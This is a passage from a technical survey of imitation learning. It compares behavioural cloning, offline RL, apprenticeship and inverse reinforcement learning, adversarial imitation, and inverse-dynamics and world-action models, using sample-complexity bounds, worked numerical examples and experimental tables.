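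Cloning methods can also use rewards in limited ways. One approach copies only the highest-scoring trajectories, which removes bad examples but shrinks the batch. Another estimates the value of the demonstrator's policy and improves the policy once. Kumar and colleagues prove that repeated improvement can do much better when the demonstrator is poor and a good trajectory has to combine parts of several bad ones. On seven Atari games with noisy-expert data, the single-improvement method did significantly worse than CQL, even though Kumar and colleagues tuned it with extra trials in the games.

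CQL trained on noisy data beat cloning trained on expert data by 59 percentage points on the 40-step open-and-grasp task and by 71 points on the 80-step pick-and-place task. This fits the prediction that long tasks favour methods that use rewards, but the tasks also differ in difficulty, so the horizon may not be the only cause of the larger gap.

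## Apprenticeship learning: what a transition model adds to imitation

The learners that beat cloning on the robot tasks had recorded rewards, but expert demonstrations often come without them. Apprenticeship learning tries to match the expert's long-run behaviour or infer the reward the expert was pursuing. The learner tries to reproduce the expert's results over a whole episode rather than copy single actions, and it usually needs a transition model to work out which actions will do that.

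### Matching features instead of actions

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, started from highway driving, where a driver trades off goals such as speed, following distance and choice of lane. They could drive competently but did not believe they could write down the right weights for these goals. They assumed that the reward in a state is a weighted sum of $k$ known features, $R(s)=w\cdot\phi(s)$, where each feature lies between 0 and 1 and the absolute values of the unknown weights sum to at most 1. One feature might indicate whether the car is in the right-hand lane, and another whether it has just hit something.

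The value of a policy then depends only on how much of each feature it collects:

$$\mu(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\phi(s_t)\Big],\qquad J(\pi)=w\cdot\mu(\pi).$$

If a policy's feature totals $\mu(\pi)$ are within a distance $\epsilon$ of the expert's, its value is within $\epsilon$ of the expert's under every allowed set of weights. This includes the true weights, so the learner does not need to identify them.

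The learner starts with an arbitrary policy and finds the reward weights under which the expert outperforms it by the widest margin. It uses the transition model to plan for that reward, adds the resulting policy to a collection, and repeats the search against every policy in the collection. Once the widest margin is below $\epsilon$, some mixture of the collected policies has nearly the same feature totals as the expert. The learner draws one policy from this mixture at the start of each episode. The search takes at most about $kH^2/\epsilon^2$ rounds, up to a logarithmic factor, where $H$ is the effective horizon.

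The demonstrations serve only to estimate $k$ averages, so it is enough to have

$$N\ge\frac{2kH^2}{\epsilon^2}\log\frac{2k}{\delta}$$

trajectories. The numbers of states, actions and candidate policies do not appear. In the main experiment, the world was a grid of 128 by 128 cells, and the features recorded which of 64 square blocks the learner was in. For a loss of 10% of the maximum reward with 95% confidence, the formula gives about 100,000 trajectories. Cloning with one policy for all steps has $4^{16{,}384}$ candidates on this grid, and the trajectory-counting argument gives about 227,000. For a loss of 1% the order reverses, with 10 million for feature matching and 2.3 million for cloning, because the first number grows as $1/\epsilon^2$ and the second as $1/\epsilon$.

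In the experiment, feature matching came close to the expert's performance after a few trajectories, and cloning needed far more. Two simpler imitators, which used the same action probabilities throughout each block, did better than cloning with few trajectories but never reached the expert's level because their policy class was too small. Abbeel and Ng also drove a simulated car in five styles for two minutes each. In one style, where the aim was to hit as many cars as possible, the human driver was in collision 11.7% of the time and the learned policy 13.3%.

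Unlike the cloner, the planner in these experiments knew how the world responds to actions. The choice of features also gave it a lot of information. If every state-action pair is its own feature, the worst-case loss is of order $H\sqrt{|S||A|/N}$, according to *Understanding Adversarial Imitation Learning in Small Sample Regime*. With the 100 states, 4 actions, horizon of 50 and target loss of 5 from the earlier examples, that means 40,000 trajectories, compared with 50,000 for cloning an expert who may change behaviour at every step.

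### Is the reward worth estimating?

In 2013 Piot, Geist and Pietquin, in *Learning from Demonstrations*, compared cloning with methods that first estimate a reward and then plan for it. They began with error bounds. For cloning they found the familiar quadratic growth, with a loss of at most $2H^2\epsilon_c$ for an error rate of $\epsilon_c$. The reward-estimating method they analysed is called SCIRL. It estimates the features that the expert goes on to collect after each action, uses these as inputs to a classifier of the expert's choices, and reads the classifier's weights as a reward. Its bound is

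$$C_f H\,(2H\epsilon_c+\epsilon_Q),$$

where $\epsilon_Q$ is the error in the estimated features. The coefficient $C_f$ measures how far the policy that is best for the estimated reward strays from the expert's states, and it can be much larger than 1. This bound also limits the loss under the estimated reward and not under the true one. On paper, then, estimating a reward only adds errors.

The experiments turned out differently. Piot and colleagues generated 100 random decision problems with 50 to 100 states and 5 to 10 actions, computed an optimal expert for each, and gave the learners one trajectory of 50 to 500 steps. When every state-action pair had its own random reward, cloning did well. When the reward was sparse or depended only on the state, cloning did badly and the reward-estimating methods did much better. Piot and colleagues suggest that long-run consequences matter less when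 the reward already distinguishes good actions from bad ones. Estimating a reward had a larger advantage when they changed the transition model after the demonstrations, because a cloner keeps repeating actions that suited the old model.

All the learners that estimated a reward then planned with the exact transition model, even when the transitions had been changed. The results therefore show how useful a reward estimate is when the transition model is known exactly. A model fitted to one 500-step trajectory would have no data for many of the 250 to 1,000 state-action pairs.

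### Demonstrate, plan, fly, repeat

Abbeel and Ng (2005), in *Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning in Reinforcement Learning*, took up the opposite case, in which the learner knows the reward but not the transition model. The leading algorithms of the time learned a model by deliberately steering the system into states they knew little about. That is a bad idea with a helicopter. The group's first crash happened during exploration by hand, when a human pilot moved the control sticks through their extreme ranges and the rotor head disintegrated in mid-air. Abbeel and Ng proposed a procedure with no deliberate exploration:

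1. A teacher performs the task, and the learner records the trajectories.
2. The learner fits a transition model to everything recorded so far and plans the best policy in it.
3. The learner runs this policy on the real system. If it does about as well as the teacher, the learner stops. Otherwise it adds the new trajectories to the data and returns to step 2.

They proved that, with high probability, this ends after a number of rounds that grows only polynomially with the horizon, the size of the problem and the inverse of the allowed loss. The teacher's data make the model accurate wherever the teacher goes, so the teacher's policy has roughly its true value in the model. The planned policy has at least as high a value there, since the planner could have chosen the teacher's policy. If the planned policy does clearly worse in reality, the model must overestimate its value, so the policy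 must often reach state-action pairs where the model is inaccurate. Each failed run adds data about those pairs, and only a limited number of failures can occur before the model is accurate.

At the traveller's fork, a planner whose model predicts a meadow on the right turns right once, lands in the swamp and turns left from then on. In the tree with four edges, every episode that the planner runs tests an edge on which the two models differ. About 330 such episodes identify the true model, whereas an expert who took a random path 5% of the time would need to supply 13,000 episodes. According to Abbeel and Ng, even bad demonstrations are enough if they visit the parts of the state space that a good policy uses.

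In *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Aerobatic Helicopter Flight*, Abbeel, Coates and colleagues (2006) used a pilot's flights to help find a transition model and a reward for a radio-controlled helicopter, and then planned a controller. The helicopter completed a forward flip, a sideways roll and two kinds of funnel, which no real radio-controlled helicopter had done autonomously before. Abbeel, Coates and Ng (2010) brought this line of work together in *Autonomous Helicopter Aerobatics through Apprenticeship Learning* and added a manoeuvre called chaos, which many consider the hardest in aerobatics. The helicopter learned chaos from demonstrations of in-place flips, without the demonstrations of chaos itself that behavioural cloning would have needed.

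### When no model in the class is right

The 2005 proof assumes that the true dynamics belong to the model class, which contains either all transition tables or all functions linear in known features. Real helicopters do not satisfy this assumption. Ross and Bagnell dropped it in 2012 in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, where "agnostic" means that the true system may lie outside the class.

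Without realizability, a model fitted once to a fixed batch has errors that more data cannot remove. Fitting trades accuracy where the batch has few records for accuracy where it has many, and the planner may then choose a policy that spends most of its time where the model is inaccurate. Any guarantee therefore requires the batch to cover the policy the planner chooses, which is unknown when the data are collected.

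Ross and Bagnell's remedy is to train on a mixture. Half of the data come from a fixed source, such as an expert, and half from the learner's own policies. In a simplified form, their argument runs as follows. Let $e$ be the model's average error on the mixture, measured as the share of probability that it puts on the wrong next states. The error on either half is then at most $2e$. By the simulation lemma, the model then misjudges the value of each of the two policies by at most $2H^2e$, so the learner loses at most

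$$4H^2e$$

against the expert. With a horizon of 50, an error of 0.05% already allows a loss of 5. But the bound contains no coverage coefficient for the learner's policy, whereas with expert data alone that coefficient can be infinite. If the comparator is some other policy with single-policy concentrability $C^*$, the bound becomes $2(1+C^*)H^2e$.

The learner's half of the data depends on the model that the learner is trying to fit. Ross and Bagnell therefore repeat the process over many rounds, updating the model with an online learning algorithm whose average error approaches that of the best single model in hindsight. The guarantee is for the average over the rounds. If even the best model in the class has a large error on the mixture, the corresponding loss remains.

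Both remedies require running half-trained policies on the real system. A learner with only a fixed batch of data, such as a hospital's ten years of treatment records, cannot do this. It has to rely on penalties for unsupported actions or, like MILO, on a larger batch that other people have recorded.

### The exact value of a known model

In problems with few enough states to list, theorists know quite precisely how many demonstrations a transition model saves. Rajaraman and colleagues gave the learner the exact transition model, the distribution of starting states and $N$ trajectories from a deterministic expert, but no rewards. Cloning cannot use the model or the starting distribution, because maximum likelihood does not favor any action in states missing from the data.

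Their algorithm, MIMIC-MD, splits the trajectories at random into two halves and copies the expert in every state that occurs in the first half. Some trajectories in the second half pass through a state that is missing from the first, and these show where the expert goes afterwards. The algorithm counts how often these trajectories reach each state and action at each step. It then uses the model to choose actions in the other states so that its own episodes would reach each state and action about as often.

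This works better than matching everything because rarer events have smaller errors. The frequency of an event with probability $p$, estimated from $N$ trajectories, is typically off by about $\sqrt{p/N}$. If the learner matches the frequencies of all states at one step, their probabilities add up to 1 and the errors add up to at most about $\sqrt{|S|/N}$, which gives a loss of order $H\sqrt{|S|/N}$ over $H$ steps. MIMIC-MD matches only the episodes that have already passed through a missing state, and their total probability is at most of order $|S|H/N$. The errors at one step then add up to at most about $\sqrt{|S|\cdot|S|H/N^2}=|S|\sqrt H/N$, which gives a loss of order $|S|H^{3/2}/N$ over $H$ steps.

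For 100 states, a horizon of 50 and a target loss of 5, the rates give these numbers, without constants:

| Learner | Loss | Trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning, no model | $\lvert S\rvert H^2/N$ | 50,000 |
| Matching all frequencies, known model | $H\sqrt{\lvert S\rvert/N}$ | 10,000 |
| MIMIC-MD, known model | $\lvert S\rvert H^{3/2}/N$ | 7,100 |

The model reduces the number of trajectories needed by a factor of $\sqrt H$, or about seven. All three rates allow the expert to behave differently at every step. If the expert behaves the same way throughout, cloning needs about 1,390 trajectories, so in this example knowing that about the expert reduces the number of trajectories more than a perfect transition model does.

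Rajaraman, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally*, showed that the power of the horizon cannot be improved, because with three or more states every learner that knows the model can still lose on the order of $H^{3/2}/N$. They also proved that MIMIC-MD runs in polynomial time, which had been unclear because its objective is a polynomial of degree $H$ in the policy's probabilities. They explain that knowing the model helps because a learner without it cannot recover from a mistake. A driver who has left the road, for example, needs to know how the car responds to steer back. Recovering at one step cancels part of the damage from an earlier mistake.

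When the transition model is known, the learner can also benefit from knowing that the expert is optimal. For problems with three states and a reward only at the end, the 2021 paper gives an algorithm whose loss is of order $1/N$, regardless of the horizon $H$. If the expert may be suboptimal, the loss is at least of order $\sqrt H/N$. Without a model, knowing that the expert is optimal doesn't improve the worst-case loss.

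None of this helps a learner that has only the expert's trajectories. The lower bound of $|S|H^2/N$ applies to every way of using the batch, including fitting a model to it and then running MIMIC-MD, so the model has to come from another source, such as a simulator or a larger data set. The model also has to be accurate. MIMIC-MD tolerates some model error, but a model that misplaces 0.1% of the probability at each step can produce an error of about 1.2 in a policy's value over 50 steps. Errors of this size for both the learner and the expert would add up to half the target loss.

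Learning the model by trial also takes a lot of data. MB-TAIL, a 2023 method, does this and matches MIMIC-MD's number of demonstrations. By its bound, the running example takes about 200 million practice episodes to save 43,000 demonstrations. That figure is a worst-case guarantee and the actual number may be far lower, but the trade makes sense only where episodes take almost no resources.

### Adversarial imitation

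Most later methods turn feature matching into a game, an approach called adversarial imitation learning. An adversary picks the reward, from some class, under which the expert most outperforms the learner, and the learner changes its policy to close the gap. The best-known version, GAIL (2016), uses neural networks for both players. On simulated locomotion tasks with 1,000 steps, such methods have nearly matched the expert from a single demonstration, while cloning could not.

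The general bounds cannot explain this, since $H\sqrt{|S|/N}$ gives no useful limit on the loss when $N$ is 1. *Understanding Adversarial Imitation Learning in Small Sample Regime* attributes it to the structure of the tasks. In locomotion, a wrong action makes the figure fall, and it earns no reward after that. The cliff path from earlier is the same kind of problem. The learner can match the expert's states at later steps only if it has not fallen, so trying to match them shows it which actions to take earlier, even in states that no demonstration contains. For such problems the paper proves that the loss is at most of order $\min\{1,\sqrt{|S|/N}\}$, regardless of the horizon. When each state leads only to itself, later steps carry no information about earlier choices, and the loss can be as large as $H\sqrt{|S|/N}$.

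*Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Li, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) adds a learned transition model. Its algorithm, MB-AIL, runs the current policy for an episode, updates the adversary's reward, and keeps every transition model that fits the recorded transitions almost as well as the best one. It then adopts the policy with the highest value under any of these models. This is the opposite of pessimism, and it is reasonable only because the learner can collect new transitions to check whether the optimistic model was right.

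Their analysis separates the two kinds of data. Expert demonstrations identify the reward, and practice episodes identify the transition model. If an episode's total reward is at most 1, MB-AIL needs about

$$\frac{\sigma_E^2\log|\mathcal R|}{\epsilon^2}+\frac{\log|\mathcal R|}{\epsilon}$$

demonstrations, where $\mathcal R$ is the reward class and $\sigma_E^2$ is the largest variance of the expert's total reward under any candidate reward. Cloning a deterministic expert takes about $\log|\Pi|/\epsilon$. The variance of a total between 0 and 1 is at most 0.25. With this value, and ignoring constants, the formulas give the following numbers for 100 states and 4 actions with one policy for all steps:

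| Loss, as a share of the maximum | Cloning | MB-AIL, 150 candidate rewards | MB-AIL, any subset of state-action pairs may pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,390 | 175 | 9,700 |
| 1% | 13,900 | 13,000 | 721,000 |
| 0.1% | 139,000 | 1.3 million | 70 million |

MB-AIL needs fewer demonstrations than cloning when there are few plausible rewards and the target is loose, but more when the target is strict or the reward could be almost anything. With only one candidate reward, MB-AIL is ordinary reinforcement learning and needs no expert.

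If the expert is deterministic, randomness in the environment doesn't affect cloning, because the expert always takes the same action in a given state. But MB-AIL has to estimate the expert's average return, and chance variation in the recorded episodes makes that estimate noisier. If the environment is deterministic too, the variance is zero and MB-AIL's sample requirement also falls to order $1/\epsilon$. If the expert randomises, both methods need on the order of $1/\epsilon^2$ samples, with a factor of $\log|\Pi|$ for cloning and $\log|\mathcal R|$ for MB-AIL.

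Li and colleagues then tested a neural-network version on three simulated locomotion tasks, with 64 expert trajectories for each. The table shows total reward averaged over three runs. OPT-AIL is an adversarial method that does not learn a transition model.

| Task | Expert | Cloning | OPT-AIL | MB-AIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,609 | 2,857 | 3,439 | 3,451 |
| Walker2d | 4,637 | 2,697 | 4,238 | 4,170 |
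| Humanoid | 5,885 | 343 | 2,014 | 5,816 |

Cloning was the only one of these methods that never practised, so its low scores mostly reflect the value of practice. The comparison with OPT-AIL better shows the effect of the model, which made almost no difference on the two simpler bodies but nearly tripled the reward on the humanoid.

### Results from 2026

A learner can avoid the slow $1/\epsilon^2$ rate by changing its goal slightly. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Benefits of Regularization*, add two penalties to the adversarial game, one for policies that stray from a reference policy and one for large rewards. With $K$ practice episodes and $N$ demonstrations, the remaining gap is of order $1/K+1/N$, even when the expert randomises. The penalties make the objective curve like a bowl, so near the optimum an estimation error of size $1/\sqrt N$ worsens the objective only by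 its square, $1/N$.

This does not contradict the lower bound of order $\sigma/\sqrt N$ for imitating an expert who randomises, because the theorem bounds the gap in the penalised game, not the reward lost against the expert. The rate also holds for penalties of a fixed size. Zhou and colleagues say their result complements the lower bounds for ordinary imitation. Their algorithm learns values directly, without estimating a transition model, so the faster rate comes from the penalties and not from a model.

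The other recent line of work tries to reduce the practice that adversarial imitation needs. Several experimental groups had found that starting from a cloned policy helps very little, because the policy deteriorates as soon as adversarial training begins. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, traced this deterioration to the adversary. Its reward starts out random, so the first updates optimize a good policy for a meaningless goal.

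Their solution is to obtain the starting reward from the cloned policy as well. They assume an expert who randomises in a particular way, choosing each action with probability $\exp(Q_h(s,a)-V_h(s))$. Here $Q_h$ is the value of taking the action, $V_h$ is the value of the state, and both include a bonus for randomness. Taking logarithms gives

$$\log\pi^E_h(a|s)=r_h(s,a)+\mathbb{E}\big[V_{h+1}(s')\big]-V_h(s).$$

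The right-hand side is the true reward plus the change in value from one state to the next. These changes cancel along an episode except at the starting state, so the difference in value between any two policies is the same under this altered reward as under the true one. The logarithm of the cloned policy's probabilities is therefore a usable first guess at the reward, and one round of cloning provides both the initial policy and the initial reward.

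Xu and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, adversarial training that starts from a cloned policy has a smaller loss than standard adversarial imitation, and their experiments support this. The improvement is in the number of practice episodes needed. More practice does not remove the error from having few demonstrations, which is of order $H\sqrt{|S||A|/N}$ in their analysis.

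## Whether the policy or the transition model is simpler to learn

The bounds for cloning grow with $\log|\Pi|$, and the bounds for planning grow with $\log|M|$. Apart from the effects of coverage and the horizon, the method that searches the larger class needs more data, and which class is larger depends on the problem.

### Counting the candidates

Identifying one of $k$ candidates takes $\log k$ nats of information. In the running example, with 100 states and 4 actions, a stationary deterministic policy takes $100\log 4$, or 139 nats. An unstructured transition model has 39,600 free probabilities to estimate, 99 for each of the 400 state-action pairs, since each pair's 100 probabilities sum to 1. Even if transitions are deterministic, the model takes $400\log 100$, or 1,842 nats, about 13 times as many as the policy.

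The transition model can also be simpler to learn than the policy. Suppose a player moves through a maze of 50 by 50 cells by pressing one of four buttons, and the learner can see the walls but doesn't know which button moves the player in which direction. There are only 24 ways to match buttons to directions, so specifying the transition model takes ln 24 ≈ 3.2 nats. A policy for reaching a fixed exit must specify a button in each of the 2,500 cells, which takes up to 2,500 ln 4 ≈ 3,466 nats.

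| Problem | Policy | Transition model |
|---|---|---|
| 100 states, 4 actions, certain outcomes | 139 nats | 1,842 nats |
| 100 states, 4 actions, random outcomes | 139 nats | 39,600 free numbers |
| Maze with visible walls | up to 3,466 nats | 3.2 nats |
| Maze with hidden walls | up to 3,466 nats | about 3,400 nats |

In the last row, the model also has to record whether there is a wall between each of 4,900 pairs of neighbouring cells, which almost eliminates its advantage for a single exit. Its other advantage, that it works for every exit, remains.

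The 3,466-nat figure includes policies that walk in circles, which no expert would follow. Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2018) point out in *Model-based RL in Contextual Decision Processes* that a model class is never smaller than the set of optimal policies derived from it, since each model yields one plan. If the expert always takes the shortest path to a known exit and breaks ties in a known way, the maze with visible walls has only 24 candidate policies, and a cloner that searches just those also needs 3.2 nats. But to list them, the cloner has to plan in each of the 24 models. The model's advantage in the maze therefore comes from knowledge of the expert's goal and how the expert chooses a path, which an ordinary cloning network doesn't use.

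### An exponential gap for learners that explore

Sun and colleagues proved that the choice of class can make an exponential difference. Their examples are factored problems, in which the state consists of several variables and each variable depends on only a few others. For example, a machine with 20 dials of 4 settings each has about a trillion states. If the next setting of each dial depends only on the action and on one dial, then with two actions and a horizon of 20, a model that may change at every step has only 12,800 probabilities.

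For a family of at most $2^H$ such problems, a learner that searches the transition models needs a number of trajectories polynomial in the horizon. A learner that sees the state only through the outputs of the candidate value functions and policies needs on the order of $2^H$ trajectories, or about a million for a horizon of 20, because these outputs don't reveal how the dials are set, which is the information that makes the problem easy. Sun and colleagues note that a richer set of candidate functions can reveal the dials and remove the gap.

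These learners collect their own data without an expert. Demonstrations change the result because the learner no longer has to search. A learner that clones demonstrations of the optimal policy has at most $2^{20}$ candidates, or 13.9 nats. By the trajectory-counting bound, it needs about 139 trajectories to come within a tenth of the maximum reward, even though it too has access to the state only through its candidate policies.

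### Functions that are hard to compute

A small class can still contain functions that a practical network cannot compute. *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning* (Feng and Zhong, 2023) compares how complex a circuit or network must be to represent the transition model, the optimal policy and the optimal value function.

In their first family of problems, the state contains a logical formula with $n$ yes-or-no variables. The learner can give up at once for a reward of 0.5, or set the variables one at a time and earn 1 if the formula is true and 0 otherwise. The transition model is trivial, since each action just sets one variable. But the best first action depends on whether any setting makes the formula true, which is an NP-complete problem. A network with a fixed number of layers and a reasonable width can represent the model, but it cannot represent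 the optimal policy or the value function unless a widely held conjecture about computation is false.

In Feng and Zhong's second family of problems, the state contains a logic circuit, each action computes one gate, and the reward depends on the circuit's final output. The optimal policy is easy to represent because it only has to keep computing gates whose inputs are ready, but the value function is hard because it has to give the final output in advance. They conclude that the model may be the easiest to represent, then the policy, then the value function. Two earlier papers had compared only models and value functions. In the more rigorous one, from 2023, the gap was small enough that a shallow network could represent both.

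The hierarchy holds for these constructions but not in general. An expert who always turns right has a one-line policy however complicated the roads are. In the formula example, the model is simple, but a planner still has to find out whether the formula can be true. Nair and Doshi-Velez leave out this computation by assuming a planning oracle. The amount of data needed is separate from the amount of computation. A policy class whose only member is "search for a setting that works" has a log size of zero nats, so there is nothing to learn from data, although running that policy could take a very long time. Representation affects the data requirement when the learner uses a generic network, which has to be large to contain a complicated function.

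### Inferring the action from two successive states

Unlike a transition model, an inverse dynamics model infers the action from a state and the state that followed it. This helps when most of the data lacks actions, as in videos of people driving or playing games. *Behavioral Cloning from Observation* (2018) describes an early method in which the learner acts by itself to learn an inverse model, uses it to label demonstrations that lack actions, and then clones the labelled demonstrations. Other methods use the video data to predict the next state, then infer which action leads there.

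Morin, Byeon and colleagues (2026), in *On the Sample Efficiency of Inverse Dynamics Models for Semi-Supervised Imitation Learning*, show that both kinds of method learn the same policy if there are unlimited unlabelled data and the networks are large enough. They also prove that this policy $\hat\pi$ is at least as accurate as the inverse model $\hat h$ that produced it:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^E\,\|\,\hat\pi)\;\le\;\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{KL}(h^*\,\|\,\hat h),$$

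where $h^*$ is the true inverse model and the KL divergences are averaged over the expert's states. So if an inverse model needs fewer labelled actions than a cloned policy to reach a given accuracy, going through the inverse model saves labels. This might seem unlikely, because an inverse model has twice as many inputs as a policy. Morin and colleagues argue that it happens often, because the inverse model tends to be simpler and less random than the expert's policy.

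They tested the first reason on mazes of 10 by 10, 20 by 20 and 50 by 50 cells. Because the expert never walks into a wall, the difference between two successive positions determines the action, and a linear classifier with 20 parameters is enough for the inverse model. With enough data, this classifier was always right in every maze, while a linear cloner never reached perfect accuracy. A cloner with five hidden layers and about 41,000 parameters did, but it needed more labelled data than the linear inverse model, and the gap widened with the size of the maze. When the goal moved between episodes in the smallest maze, the cloner needed the goal's position as an input, while the inverse model didn't.

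These results count only action labels. In the maze tests, Morin and colleagues gave the inverse model the expert's true next cell in every state, as if it had learned this from unlimited video. By the count above, describing the expert's route takes up to 3,466 nats and describing what each button does takes only 3.2, so the labelled data had to supply only the 3.2 nats. The experiment shows that video can replace most of the labels, but not that the learner needs less data overall.

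To test the second reason, randomness, they used an open grid of 20 by 20 cells with the start and the goal in opposite corners. The expert moved right with some probability and otherwise down, so every path it took was equally short. With few labels, the cloner's reward fell as the expert became more random, while the policy based on the inverse model was much less affected. The next cell determines the action, however random the expert is. But a more random expert also spreads its visits over more cells, which leaves fewer labels per cell, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

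Labelling with an inverse model did far better than cloning in nine of 16 Procgen video games and little or no better in the rest, given 2.6 million unlabelled transitions. The average gain was larger in games where the character moves only when the player presses a button than in games with gravity, momentum or moving platforms, which fits the explanation based on simplicity. Morin and colleagues also changed a method called LAPO, which uses unlabelled video to learn a compressed code for the change between two frames. LAPO learns to translate codes into actions using codes predicted from the current frame alone. Their version uses codes computed from both frames and consistently did better. Both versions tended to fall behind when labels were plentiful.

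### When an inverse model fails

An inverse model can recover the action only if the next state reveals it. *Towards Generalisable Imitation Learning Through Conditioned Transition Estimation and Online Behaviour Alignment* (2026) points out that methods that use inverse models assume different state-action pairs always lead to different next states, but a player in a closed corner stays put after pressing either "up" or "left". Morin and colleagues tested an inverse model in a 50 by 50 maze where the player sometimes fails to move. When the position doesn't change, the model can only predict the action from the expert's habits, but it still needed fewer labels than behavior cloning as long as the player moved some of the time.

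Unobserved factors cause a similar problem. In *Adversarial Active Exploration for Inverse Dynamics Model Learning* (2018), no method, not even the one trained directly on expert demonstrations, learned a successful inverse model for a task in which a robot slides an object and the outcome depends partly on factors it cannot observe. *Concurrent Training Improves the Performance of Behavioral Cloning from Observation* (2020) notes that the inverse model may be harder to learn than the policy, and recommends starting with ordinary behavioral cloning in that case.

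Morin and colleagues also assume that the unlabelled data come from the same expert doing the same task as the labelled data. Internet videos rarely meet this condition.

### Predicting the future from the same demonstrations

Without any extra video, the learner has to predict the next state from the demonstrations themselves. Schäfer, Choudhury and colleagues (2026), in *When does predictive inverse dynamics outperform behavior cloning?*, ask whether it still helps to predict a future state first and then infer the action. Their first theorem compares the smallest possible squared errors in predicting the expert's action $a$ with and without knowledge of the true future state $s'$. Knowing the future reduces the error by

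$$\Delta=\mathbb{E}_s\big[\mathrm{Var}_{s'|s}\big(\mathbb{E}[a\,|\,s,s']\big)\big],$$

which is the part of the variation in the expert's actions that the future state explains.

In practice the learner must predict the future, and prediction errors add bias. If the two methods are otherwise equally biased, the theory favours predicting the future as long as the added squared bias is at most $\Delta$. Suppose a driver's steering has a variance of 0.09 in a given state, and the next state explains 0.04 of it. The added bias in the steering can then be at most 0.2. According to the abstract of the ICML version, the prediction also adds variance, which makes the condition harder to meet.

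The theorem is less favourable than it looks, because the learner calculates the predicted future from the current state, so the prediction adds no information about the expert's action. Suppose the expert turns left ($-1$) or right ($+1$) at a junction with equal probability. A cloner that minimises squared error predicts 0, with an error of 1, and drives straight into the wall. A learner given the true future has an error of 0. If the future is instead drawn at random from a perfect predictor, the learner picks the wrong side half the time, and its average squared error is 2. However, it always turns left or right, as the expert does. Predicting the future helps here because it commits the learner to one option. A cloner that learns the probabilities of left and right with the logarithmic loss would do just as well.

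In experiments by Schäfer and colleagues, predicting the future took fewer demonstrations than cloning. They recorded 50 human trajectories for each of four two-dimensional navigation tasks and measured how many demonstrations each method needed to reach a given share of the best performance. The table shows the number for cloning divided by the number for the predictive method.

| Share of best performance | Four room | Zigzag | Maze | Multiroom | Average |
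|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 3.25 |
| 90% | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 3.5 |
| 95% | 4 | 1.33 | 5 | 1.5 | 3 |

The ratios are coarse because the experiment used only eight batch sizes between 1 and 50. The advantage also grew when a deterministic route-planning program supplied the demonstrations. Such an expert has no variation to explain, so $\Delta$ is zero and cannot account for the gain. Schäfer and colleagues point to the smaller prediction errors on the program's more uniform paths. The predictor may also contribute. It finds the closest recorded state and returns the state that followed it, which steers the agent back towards a recorded path and so limits compounding errors.

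Another test used a 36-second tour with 11 milestones in a commercial 3D video game. The predictive method reached 87% of the milestones with 15 demonstrations, while cloning needed 25 to reach 81%. The predictor replayed the states of a single recorded tour, which suits a task with a fixed route.

### World-action models and world models

Robotics researchers call systems that predict a future and then infer the action world-action models. Yu (2026), in *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models*, examines what such a system could achieve with unlimited demonstrations, exact training and a class that contains the right answer. If $h$ is the history the system has seen and $y$ the predicted future, its probability of taking action $a$ is

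$$\int p(y\,|\,h)\,p(a\,|\,h,y)\,dy=p(a\,|\,h),$$

which is exactly what a cloner learns. Any world-action model also behaves identically to some direct policy, and the reverse is true as well, so predicting the future doesn't extend what an imitator can do. It can still reduce the amount of data needed or make training easier, which the theorem leaves out. Yu gives no sample-complexity bounds.

The equality holds only if the system samples futures in proportion to their probability. Suppose the expert takes action 0 in 60% of cases, reaching one future, and action 1 in the other 40%, reaching another. A system that samples futures in these proportions takes each action as often as the expert does, while one that always picks the likelier future takes action 0 every time.

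A planner instead compares the predicted outcomes of the available actions, so with an exact model it makes up a suboptimal expert's whole shortfall. A trained world-action model contains part of the necessary information, because Bayes' rule gives

$$p(y\,|\,h,a)=\frac{p(y\,|\,h)\,p(a\,|\,h,y)}{p(a\,|\,h)}.$$

To plan with a transition model, the learner has to predict the outcome of each action and compare the predictions. This works only for actions the expert sometimes took, and only if the expert's reasons for choosing them are in the data.

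The second condition can fail even when the batch contains every action. Suppose a doctor gives a drug to the half of patients who look strong, the records don't mention strength, and exactly the treated patients recover. The drug may have cured them, or strong patients may recover anyway. The records are the same in both cases, but if everyone got the drug, all the patients would recover in the first case and only half in the second. Nair and Doshi-Velez avoid this problem by assuming that the learner observes each patient's context.

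Yu quantifies the first condition with a problem much like the traveller's fork. The expert always takes an action that gives a reward of 0.5, while the other action gives either 1 or 0. A cloner or world-action model copies the expert, so it can lose 0.5 compared with the optimum. With only demonstrations, the lowest expected loss a learner can guarantee is 0.25, which it gets by flipping a coin. A single trial of the other action reduces the loss to zero.

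### Learning the expert's value function

A learner can also search for the expert's value function, which gives the future reward from taking an action and then following the expert. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* shows that this function can be far simpler than the expert's policy, because it can ignore details that don't affect the reward. In one family of problems, the observations contain a lot of irrelevant noise that the expert's choices may depend on. Any policy class that covers all the possible experts is exponentially large, while a single two-dimensional class of value functions works for all of them. In Feng and Zhong's circuit problems, the policy is simple and the value function is complex, so neither is simpler in general.

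The paper's algorithm, OVI, exploits simple value functions by questioning the expert during its own episodes, as DAgger does. The number of questions grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate value functions and doesn't depend on the size of the policy class, but it rises steeply as the target loss shrinks. With two candidate value functions, two actions, a horizon of 2, a maximum reward of 1 and a target loss of 0.1, the bound is about 150,000 questions, leaving out constants and logarithms of $1/\delta$. A variant needs only about 550 questions but about 150,000 practice episodes.

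A learner with a fixed batch cannot use this shortcut. The paper proves that even with two steps per episode and two candidate value functions, the learner can need on the order of $|S|/\epsilon$ expert trajectories. With 10,000 states and a target loss of 0.1, that is about 100,000 trajectories, the same order as for a cloner that records the expert's choice in each state separately. A learner that matches the expert's return without matching its actions visits states that the demonstrations don't cover.

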